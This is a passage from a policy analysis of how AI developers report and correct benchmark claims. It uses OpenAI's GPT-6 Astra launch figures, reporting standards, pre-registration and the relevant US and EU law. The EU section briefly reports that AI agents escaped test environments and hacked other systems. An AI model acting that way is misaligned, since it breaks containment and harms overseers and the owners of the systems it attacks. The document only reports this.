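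Sarma and colleagues argue that people planning for advanced AI should prepare for plausible and serious outcomes without waiting for agreement on how likely they are, as defence planners do with wars. Testing can also be too slow. CAISI, for example, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 a month after news of the launch.

The weakness of this argument is that the claimant often supplies L as well as the evidence. Under a rule that responds to every large L, a company could move policy simply by describing a larger catastrophe. Officials need their own estimate of the harm, and they should also count the harm that the precaution may cause.

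It helps to separate actions by how much they depend on the claim being true. Moving to post-quantum cryptography was worthwhile both before and after Anthropic's papers, so NIST could recommend it without settling every question about them. Applying security updates faster also depends little on such claims. The case for permanently banning a model depends much more on whether the claims about it are true. A temporary limit on the model's use in a power grid, with a review date, may be justified while testers check them.

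Faster official testing would reduce the need to guess. 虎嗅网 reports that CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. Three days may be enough to find that a model's safeguards fail easily, but it is too little to rule out a dangerous ability, since testers need time to find the harness and settings that bring it out. Officials should therefore be able to issue a warning based on a 72-hour report, but not withdraw one. The lattice review suggests gaining time another way, by having companies show their results to outside experts before publication.

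### What to ask before citing a launch figure

1. Where did the figure first appear, and what did it cover? DeepSeek's $5.576 million was for training V3, not for the whole project or for R1.
2. Who ran the test, and what does that organisation gain if people believe it? Name the developer in the policy document, even if the document that cites it does not.
3. Has anyone tested the same claim independently? A later evaluation may use a newer rival or measure a different kind of cost.
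4. Does the test measure the ability that the policy concerns? A score for repairing software is indirect evidence about military planning.
5. Is the figure still current? Give the date, the model version and the version of the test, and look for anything newer.
6. Would the recommendation change if the true figure were half or twice as large? If not, the case for the policy should rest on something else.
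7. How much of the evidence is secret, and does the conclusion follow from the public part alone?
8. What result would reverse the decision, who will look for it, and by what date?

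## Reporting a result so that others can check it

A developer already knows most of the details that outsiders have to search for, such as which version it tested, in which harness and how many times. It can report these in a few lines. Nine items are enough for most benchmark scores. The table applies them to the claim on OpenAI's launch page that "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", using ARC Prize's published results.

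| What to state | For the 99.9% score | On OpenAI's launch page? |
|---|---|---|
| Version: the exact name customers can order | gpt-6-astra | The name is there, but not tied to this test |
| Harness: whose it is and what it changes | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and shortens long histories | A footnote mentions two changed settings without naming them |
| Reasoning effort, and how the company chose it | High, the best of six levels | Only "maximum at any effort" |
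| Attempts | One run at each effort level | No |
| Tasks: which set, and any left out | The semi-private games; ARC Prize mentions no omissions | No |
| Rivals' conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ran in the standard harness | No |
| Error: a standard error, or the range over repeated runs | No standard error; the six runs ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% | No |
| Grader: a person, a program or a model | Software that counts levels solved and actions used | No |
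| Owner: who wrote the test, paid for it and ran it | ARC Prize owns the test and ran it | Partly, in a quotation from ARC Prize's president |

The sentence contains none of the nine. The full launch page, including its footnotes, contains parts of four, and readers have to look elsewhere for the rest.

When a language model grades the answers, the developer should name the grading model and report how often its grades matched human grades. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes.

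OpenAI did a much better job of reporting Astra's result on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. It gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid unrelated cleanup and follow the project's conventions. It printed these instructions in a footnote, and said that they resemble part of Astra's normal instructions in Codex and that it did not optimise them for the test. Another tester can use the same text, or leave it out and measure the difference.

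### The launch sentence rewritten

A version of the ARC-AGI-3 claim that covers all nine items could read:

> ARC Prize, which owns ARC-AGI-3, ran GPT-6 Astra (gpt-6-astra) on the benchmark's semi-private games. Astra scored 99.9% at high reasoning effort, in a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between turns and shortens long histories. This was the best of six runs, one at each effort level; the lowest score was 96.7%. ARC Prize did not report a margin of error or any omitted games. Software calculates the score from the levels solved and the actions used. In the standard harness, Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, and its best score was 62.7%; Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 7.8%.

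OpenAI would still have to confirm that ARC Prize tested the version OpenAI sells as gpt-6-astra. The word "saturates" is gone because Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum in the standard harness.

The rewrite has 106 words, compared with eight in the original. Notes of that length for all forty rows of the launch tables would total about 4,200 words. A table with one column per item would be much shorter, because many rows share the same conditions.

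An opening paragraph has no room for 106 words, but the most important condition takes only 20: "Astra scores up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with our API's memory features, and up to 62.7% in the standard harness." The other items can go in a note.

A writer can decide which conditions belong in the headline by comparing each one's effect on the score with the lead over the nearest rival. Changing the harness added 37.2 points to Astra's best score, which is more than Astra's lead over Opus 5 in the standard harness (32.5 points at most). The harness should therefore appear in the same sentence as the score. Within the adapter, the choice of effort level changed the score by only 3.2 points, so it can go in a note.

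### What the existing standards require

The broadest official guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the third part recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in a score, consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, and qualify their claims. NIST lists releasing transcripts, the full record of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

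NIST's guidance still appears to be a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's guidance, published in July, cites the draft, and in early December NIST's news list for the centre responsible included no final version. That centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

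The Princeton researchers think the draft pays too little attention to reliability. Suppose two agents each solve an average of 70 out of 100 tasks on a test. One solves the same 70 tasks every time, and the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. Over five runs, the first agent solves 70 tasks in every run, while the second solves only about 17 that consistently. A customer could safely give the first agent those 70 kinds of task, but the average score doesn't distinguish it from the second. The researchers want evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly.

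Transcripts are worth publishing because they can reveal problems that final scores do not. For example, transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, showed that the models' most common rule violation was making wrong charges and refunds.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. NIST applied statistical models called generalised linear mixed models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A launch page doesn't need anything so elaborate, but a statistician could apply the method later if the developer published the results for each question.

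*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a much more specific standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemistry and biology knowledge. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and interpretation of the results. A developer should state, for example, how many questions the test has, which safeguards were on and how many times it ran the test.

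Two of STREAM's criteria would also improve the nine-item list when a score is used in a safety decision. The developer should say how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant. However, STREAM's summary checklist has no question about who owns or paid for a test, which matters a great deal for a benchmark like FrontierMath.

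The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses companies more than individual tests. Researchers score each developer out of 100 on how much it discloses. *GardenBench* lists computational methods, labour practices and real-world effects among the index's subjects. A company could therefore get a high total and still publish a benchmark score that nobody can check.

All of these standards would work better with a shared file format. For most purposes, the file would need only one row for each attempt, with the task's identifier, the settings and the result. A test with 500 tasks and five attempts at each would produce a small file of 2,500 rows. With such a file for GPT-5 and o3, a reader could have counted the tasks on which the two models' results differed instead of estimating the number. For a private test, the developer could publish the identifiers and results without the questions.

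Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, already saves a structured log of each run, so testers who use it can exchange records easily. NIST is developing templates for describing models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) presents a first public draft, which NIST intends to submit for development into an international standard. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters and leaves whole AI systems to later work, so it fits launch scores poorly, because they often depend on a harness as well.

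Unlike the voluntary American documents, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety chapter to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. As the International Network notes, an appendix requires their evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from the ability under test and not from a flaw in the procedure), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. But the public gets at most a summary of these reports, so outsiders can't use them to check a launch claim.

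| Standard | Who applies it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators, if they choose | Whoever receives the evaluation report |
| STREAM | Developers as a checklist, reviewers as a scorecard | The public |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers who score companies | The public |
| NIST templates (draft) | Any organisation that chooses to | The public |
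| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Mainly the AI Office |

### How much developers report

The most detailed evidence on compliance is the October 2025 study by Reed and colleagues, which scored the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports against STREAM. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately recorded the relevant passages, then judged each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the ratings and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Because of time constraints, only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

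The study gives a total of 28 criteria, but no test had to meet all of them because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (biology research), its best result | 11 of 23 |
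| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests, its best results | 5 of 19 |

The companies could improve these totals considerably by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report satisfied the criterion partially, and for eight, at least one satisfied it fully. For example, all three reports included a version of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals. Both kinds of information evidently existed and were safe to publish.

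No report satisfied the other seven criteria even partially, among them those on elicitation and example questions.

The reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM was published in August, so these totals are not evidence that companies ignored a standard they knew about. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, but repeating the study on 2026 reports would be better evidence.

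The Transparency Index suggests a less encouraging trend. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, the latest that *GardenBench* cites. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added several companies, including xAI, so the 18-point fall doesn't mean that the same companies disclosed that much less. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions, though IBM may have less to lose by doing so, since it isn't competing to have the most capable model.

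### Registering tests in advance

A company can report every published score completely and still leave out other tests it ran. Suppose a company tries its model on 20 benchmarks, and the model is exactly as good as its main rival. By chance, the model will win on about ten. If the company publishes only those wins, readers will not know about the losses, even if each published score is accurate and comes with all nine items.

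Advance registration would prevent selective reporting. Before running the tests, the company would publish a dated list of the benchmarks, settings and rival models it intends to use, and the rule for choosing the headline figure. It would then report every result on the list. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

For ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI could have registered its choice of harness and effort level in advance. The headline score would have been 62.7% with the standard harness at max effort, or 98.6% with the adapter at max effort. Registration wouldn't have forced OpenAI to choose the lower-scoring harness, but it would have stopped the company from picking the best of six effort levels afterwards.

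Developers test their models in private, so a company could run all 20 benchmarks, see the scores and then "register" the ten it won. An outsider can rule this out only if someone other than the company controls the test. For example, the owner of a private benchmark knows when a company first submitted its model and could hold the registration.

A company can register its benchmarks and selection rule even if the checkpoint and harness are still changing days before the launch. If it later has to change the harness, it can publish the change with a reason.

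Existing practice covers only part of this. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally for its dangerous-capability tests, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gives a threshold for individual benchmarks. STREAM asks developers to describe the evidence that would overturn their conclusions and say whether they registered it beforehand, but none of the three reports met that criterion. ARC Prize, an evaluator, has decided to report both harnesses, so it can't choose between them based on the score.

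Companies may object that fixed thresholds are too rigid for such a young science. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together, and propose that they register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. This is a much weaker commitment than a binding threshold because the company could still change its mind, but readers could compare the final judgement with the original plan and ask the company to explain any difference.

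### Objections to fuller reporting

Details that help a customer can also help an attacker, as Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge about evaluation results. A full description of how testers got a model to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure could serve as instructions for someone else. But the number of questions, the number of runs and the margin of error would give an attacker very little, so the risk doesn't justify leaving them out.

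For sensitive items, Reed and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous part of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen. A company can also show the full elicitation details to an independent body, which then publicly confirms that the work followed good practice. STREAM accepts this kind of confirmation in place of details withheld for security reasons. The confirmation's value depends on the body's independence, and METR's reviews show that a developer may keep control over what such a body can publish. Developers may also withhold details for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell these omissions from ones meant to prevent misuse unless the company gives the reason for each.

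A company can also complete a checklist without being candid. STREAM measures whether a report contains certain information, and a poor test can be thoroughly documented. OpenAI's footnote on ARC-AGI-3 is a milder example. It would earn at least some credit on most checklists, even though it leaves out the rivals' harness. Reviewers should therefore check both that a disclosure exists and that a reader would draw the right conclusion from it.

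A different problem is that shared test settings may understate what a model can do. OpenAI made this complaint about the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. The International Network distinguishes between producing answers and grading them. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers in the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. To find out how well one prompt works across several models, they should hold it constant. To find out the most a model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt to each model, and should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

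This does not fully settle the question for launch tables, where companies usually claim both that their model is highly capable and that it beats its rivals. Those claims may need two scores. ARC Prize had already produced both for Astra, so OpenAI could have printed the second as well.

The last objection is that hardly anyone reads footnotes. The Next Web left the harness out of its launch story on Astra, although OpenAI had disclosed it, and a busy customer is unlikely to be more careful than a technology reporter. Longer notes could make this worse, because a more informative document can be harder to understand, a trade-off Amironesei and Dunietz recognise. The 20-word version of the ARC-AGI-3 claim avoids most of that trade-off, because a journalist who copies the sentence also copies the condition. The full record is for the few people who will try to reproduce the score, and everyone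 else benefits if one of them finds a mistake.

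## Correcting a claim, and what the law requires

A developer can replace a mistaken launch figure within minutes, but people who have already quoted the old figure or acted on it won't know unless someone tells them. OpenAI replaced at least eight figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement during the first two days, and on 5 September 2026 the page still did not mention any change.

### The Astra revisions

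OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 pm Eastern time on 3 September, took it down and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies from that day with the 4 September version of the page. The last column below shows the figures on OpenAI's English page a day later.

| Figure | 3 Sept, 2:23 pm | 3 Sept, about 5:20 pm | 4 Sept | 5 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
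| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Newer ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese account of Forlini's article, lists three more changes but doesn't give their times. Astra's reported score on a coding test rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On the medical test HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1's reported score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's rose from 54.5% to 56.4%.

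Fable 5.1's score went from 36 correct answers out of 41 to 32, then 34, then back to 36, while Astra's stayed at 40. The gap between 40 and 36 could easily be luck, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as 40 to 32 would occur only about 1% to 2% of the time. For an evening, readers saw much stronger evidence that Astra was better at mathematics than they would have seen before or after.

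The 83% for Fable 5.1 is less certain than the other figures. Forlini may have read the wrong cell, since Sol's score in the neighbouring column is also 83%, or OpenAI may have raised the number in two steps. A dated log of changes would show which happened.

The hallucination rate appears to measure how often a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, not how often it gets facts wrong. OpenAI writes elsewhere on the page that Astra is "three times less likely" than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. That fits the original figures' ratio of 2.9, but not the evening figures' ratio of 4.7.

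Outsiders can't judge whether chance explains the change in this rate. The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy, quoted in The Next Web, found that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items. If the test had 500 items, Astra went from 21 hallucinations to 10, a difference that two runs of the same model might occasionally produce. If it had 5,000, Astra went from 210 to 100, which is too large a drop to be chance.

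OpenAI's translated pages also disagreed on 10 September. The Japanese page listed Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Dutch page listed it at 87.8%, a difference of one problem. The Dutch page also had no Astra score for Humanity's Last Exam, the test on which Astra trails three Claude models in the English table. Without dates on the changes, readers can't tell which version is the latest.

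### Verification and silent changes

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be "our best estimate of available model performance".

That explanation works well for a change of 0.2 points but poorly for a drop of nearly ten points in a rival's score. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI chose one run over another. A company that reruns a test only when it dislikes the result will publish scores that are too high on average, even if it conducts every run honestly.

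The change to Sol's ExploitBench score is easier to understand. The test has only 20 vulnerabilities, so 5.5% is an average of 1.1 successful exploits and 11.5% is an average of 2.3. Either figure is defensible if it is labeled, and OpenAI now gives both, one in the table and one in a footnote. It still hasn't reconciled its two explanations for the difference.

The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.9%. OpenAI described such adjustments as normal checking. But ARC Prize's published results include both scores, 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced the score from the highest effort setting with the best score from any setting, so it probably wasn't correcting an error.

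Checking figures before publication is normal, and developers don't need to keep a public record of every draft. After publication, other people may be relying on a figure, so the developer should log every change to it, including small ones. If a draft has gone to the press, journalists may already have written their stories, so the developer should send them the new figure and the reason for the change, but doesn't need to publish a notice.

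Unannounced changes can also lead people to suspect cheating. Three days after the launch, a Chinese technology outlet published 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026), whose headline claims that OpenAI was caught cheating on its benchmark scores. RedUSERS's *OpenAI no tiene claro el rendimiento de Astra* (2026) was milder, calling the corrections erratic and noting that some restored the original numbers.

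The pattern of changes doesn't support the accusation of cheating. The eight changes split evenly by count, although The Next Web thought they ran mostly in Astra's favour. Four made Astra look better (its hallucination rate and coding score, and the lower mathematics scores for Fable 5.1 and Sol), and four improved the scores of models in the comparison. By 5 September, OpenAI had reversed five of the eight. Of the remaining three, two favoured Anthropic and the third gave Astra 0.2 points. However, the largest temporary change favoured Astra, and it was online just as most readers were first able to open the page.

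### How 99.9% against 7.8% spread

OpenAI did not fix a more serious problem. The table still compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with a different harness, even though OpenAI had shown five weeks earlier how much the harness affected Sol's score.

The Next Web (TNW) has described its own part in spreading the comparison. Its launch story, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), printed 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The story did warn that outsiders had not reproduced any of the numbers at release. That was wrong for this number, because ARC Prize had run the test itself and published the results for both harnesses on launch day. A general warning also doesn't show readers what is wrong with a particular comparison.

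A second story, TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, called ARC Prize's remark about human parity "third-party verification of a genuine jump". An outside body had measured the result, but the parity claim was also based on the run with the memory features. Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI’s answer to Fable, begins rolling out* put the same two scores side by side and described the benchmark as solved.

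Journalists could have avoided the mistake on the first day. Buntz (2026) put the standard score in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and explained the adapter in the opening paragraph. He seems to have started from the benchmark owner's results, while the other stories followed OpenAI's announcement.

New errors appeared as the story spread. Forlini gave the published score as 99.99%, and both The Next Web and 新智元 repeated it, though OpenAI's page had 99.9%. The extra digit would cut the shortfall from a perfect score from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points. IT之家 mentioned the two harnesses but wrongly said that the stronger one let Astra call more tools.

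In a new article on 6 September, The Next Web told readers that its launch story had lacked the caveat and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. But on 26 November the launch story still carried the original comparison with no correction note, so someone who found it through a search would be misled.

### How to correct a launch claim

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that he would like a norm under which companies explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. A full correction takes six steps:

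1. Mark the change beside the figure, with the date and time.
2. Keep the old figure visible, so that anyone who quoted it can recognise it.
3. Give the reason. A typing error, a new run, a different setting and a fault in the test are different things. For a new run, explain why the first one was not good enough.
4. State which sentences, charts and rankings the change affects.
5. Make the same change in translations, the system card and any video. In 2025, OpenAI corrected its GPT-5 charts in the blog post and left the faulty ones in the launch video.
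6. Tell the people most likely to have relied on the figure, such as journalists with the draft, the benchmark's owner and any rival whose score changed.

A log for the Astra page could look like the table below. OpenAI has not published a specific reason for every change, so some cells are for OpenAI to fill in. The last entry is a correction that OpenAI had not made by 5 September.

| Date | Change | Reason | Effect on the claim | Whom to tell |
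|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Sept | Hallucination rate: Astra 4.2% to 2.0%, Sol 12.2% to 9.4% | OpenAI to state | Astra's rate falls from a third of Sol's to a fifth | Journalists with the draft |
| 4 Sept | Both rates restored | OpenAI to state | Back to a third | Anyone known to have quoted 2.0% |
| 5 Sept | ExploitBench (June–August 2026): Sol 11.5% to 5.5% | The higher score used a reasoning level not on sale | Astra's lead grows from 27.5 points to 33.5 | Security customers |
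| 5 Sept | FrontierMath Tier 4: Fable 5.1 from 83% to 87.8% | OpenAI to state | Astra's lead shrinks from six problems to four | Anthropic, Epoch AI |
| Not yet made | ARC-AGI-3: add Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness | Sol and Opus 5 ran in that harness | Like-for-like lead over Sol is 54.9 points, not 92.1 | ARC Prize, journalists |

OpenAI already does much of this for its system card, which has a HealthBench entry dated 22 September. It could have kept a similar list at the bottom of the launch page, which far more people read.

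Outsiders can keep a partial log. ConductAtlas (2026) saves dated copies of companies' documents and gives each a hash, a string of characters that is computed from the text and changes if a single letter does. It detected an edit to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card between 2 and 5 September, summarised it as a change of links and rated it low in severity. Such a tracker can prove that a figure changed and roughly when, but only the developer can explain why.

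Scientific journals have stricter customs. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks a journal correcting an article to publish a dated notice listing the changes, link it to the article, and keep the earlier versions available, each with a note that a newer one exists. OpenAI came closer to this standard in October, when it publicly withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of an error. Companies edit launch pages like any other web page, perhaps because the pages are advertisements as well as technical reports.

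### Whether corrections reach the first audience

Scientific papers often cite retracted work without acknowledging the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing articles were probably written before the notice appeared, so not all of the rest ignored it. Still, a retraction is about the most prominent correction in science, with a formal notice and a label in the databases. A changed cell on a launch page has neither, so readers are probably even more likely to miss it.

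Nobody seems to have measured how many readers of a launch claim later see its correction. The Astra case suggests that corrections mainly reach people who follow the subject closely. The experiments with misleading bar charts found that even readers who see a correction keep part of the false impression. Changing the rules, as LMArena did after the dispute over Llama 4, prevents a repeat but doesn't help people the first claim misled. Delaying a launch by a day to check its claims is therefore more useful to a developer than issuing a perfect correction afterwards.

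### Which laws apply

Legislators wrote the new AI laws mainly to prevent disasters, so these laws barely apply to claims about a model's ability in mathematics or coding. Older laws on advertising and investment cover such claims, though regulators have mostly used those laws against smaller companies.

| Law | Ordinary performance claims | Safety claims | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
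| California SB 53 | No | Yes, on catastrophic risk | No well-known case under its false-statement rule |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, on catastrophic risk | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | Yes, through audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Only indirectly | Yes | Investigations reportedly planned |
| US and state consumer law | Yes | Yes, if customers rely on them | FTC orders against Workado and DoNotPay |
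| US securities law | Yes, if they matter to investors | Yes, on the same condition | SEC order against Presto Automation |

### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

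California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The rule would not cover a false score on FrontierMath or HealthBench, but it would probably cover a false statement that Astra had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

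Exploit scores are a borderline case. If a developer knowingly published a low score to suggest that its model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, California's attorney general could argue that the score was a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. That argument would be weak for Sol's 5.5%, because OpenAI discloses the 11.5% in a footnote and has a plausible reason for preferring the lower figure.

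The original proposal was tougher. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law allows up to $1 million per violation.

New York's rule, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same wording and the same exemption. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Members of the public can't sue under the act. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of the revenue that makes a developer "large", so the publicity may hurt more than the fine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't apply to anything OpenAI published in September 2026.

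*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the false-statement rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is a real danger for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It matters less for formal documents, because both states require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, no later than the model's release. A company can include this summary in its system card.

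Both laws also contain something like a correction rule. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Neither law has a similar rule for changes to test results in a system card. Legislators could add a sentence extending the 30-day rule to such changes.

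### Audits in Illinois and powers in the EU

A rule against false statements works only if someone can discover that a statement is false. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike outside readers, auditors with access to internal records could see which runs a developer left out of a risk assessment, but they probably won't check whether one model beats another at coding.

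The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information. An inaccurate benchmark score in the technical documentation could count, but the provider owes this duty of accuracy to the Commission, not to readers of the launch page.

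Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The cases would therefore concern safety and containment, not launch scores.

An older EU directive on comparative advertising fits launch tables much better. A company that compares its product with a competitor's must do so objectively, using relevant and verifiable features. In a 2006 case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that the advertiser must tell people where and how they can check the comparison. A launch table that gives rivals' scores without a source or settings would be hard to defend under that test. National courts and authorities apply the directive, and no well-known case has concerned an AI benchmark.

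### Claims that customers rely on

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product. It expects a company to have evidence for an objective claim before making it. A score of 99.9% on a named test is specific enough to count as an objective claim. "The world's most intelligent model" is probably too vague, and courts tend to treat such boasts as ordinary sales talk.

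The closest case to a launch claim is that of Workado, a small company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because the developers had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing. The 98% figure may have been right for one kind of text, but Workado sold the tool for many kinds. Under the settlement, which the FTC made final that August, Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence and email its customers about the order. The email is a legally required version of step six above, which companies rarely take voluntarily.

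The FTC reached a similar settlement with DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers.

Both companies lacked evidence for their central claim, whereas OpenAI has plenty of evidence that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a case about that score alone would fail. A case about the comparison with Sol would be stronger, since an accurate number can mislead if the company leaves out an important condition. OpenAI could point to its footnote, but the FTC has long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline, and the footnote doesn't mention Sol's harness. The FTC would still have to show that the omission was likely to affect customers' decisions, which is harder for a puzzle benchmark than for a tool's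 advertised accuracy.

New York's FAIR Business Practices Act offers another route under state law. It lets the attorney general act on even a single deceptive practice, including false advertising, according to the National Law Review. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* reports that a later amendment removed a statement of purpose under which the attorney general was not limited to acts aimed at consumers. This may have made the act's reach less clear. Many buyers of AI models are businesses, so how courts read the change will matter. The RAISE Act leaves these duties in place, so complying with that safety law doesn't answer a complaint about advertising.

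Competitors can also sue under the federal Lanham Act, which covers commercial advertising that misrepresents the qualities of another company's product. If OpenAI had left Fable 5.1 at 78% while knowing that 87.8% was right, Anthropic might have had a claim. Such a claim requires actual or likely harm, such as lost customers, which would be hard to show here because OpenAI corrected the figure within two days.

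### Claims that investors rely on

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, so people may now buy its shares because of its launch claims. Under the main anti-fraud rule, a company may not make an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the trading of its securities, or omit a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule applies to claims about safety and performance alike.

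A half-point error on one coding test is very unlikely to be material, but a false claim that a new model had overtaken every rival might be material if the share price rose on the news and fell when investors learned it was false. Investors who sue for fraud must also show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A careful internal record of how staff produced a score therefore helps an honest company defend itself.

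OpenAI is not listed yet, but the same rule applies when a private company sells shares. A listed company also makes regular disclosures, and its shares have a market price, which makes investors' losses easier to measure.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has acted on a claim about what an AI product could do. Presto Automation, a listed company, claimed that the system it sold for taking drive-through orders removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition. The SEC could apply the same rule to a developer that told investors its model had worked for days unaided when staff had repeatedly stepped in.

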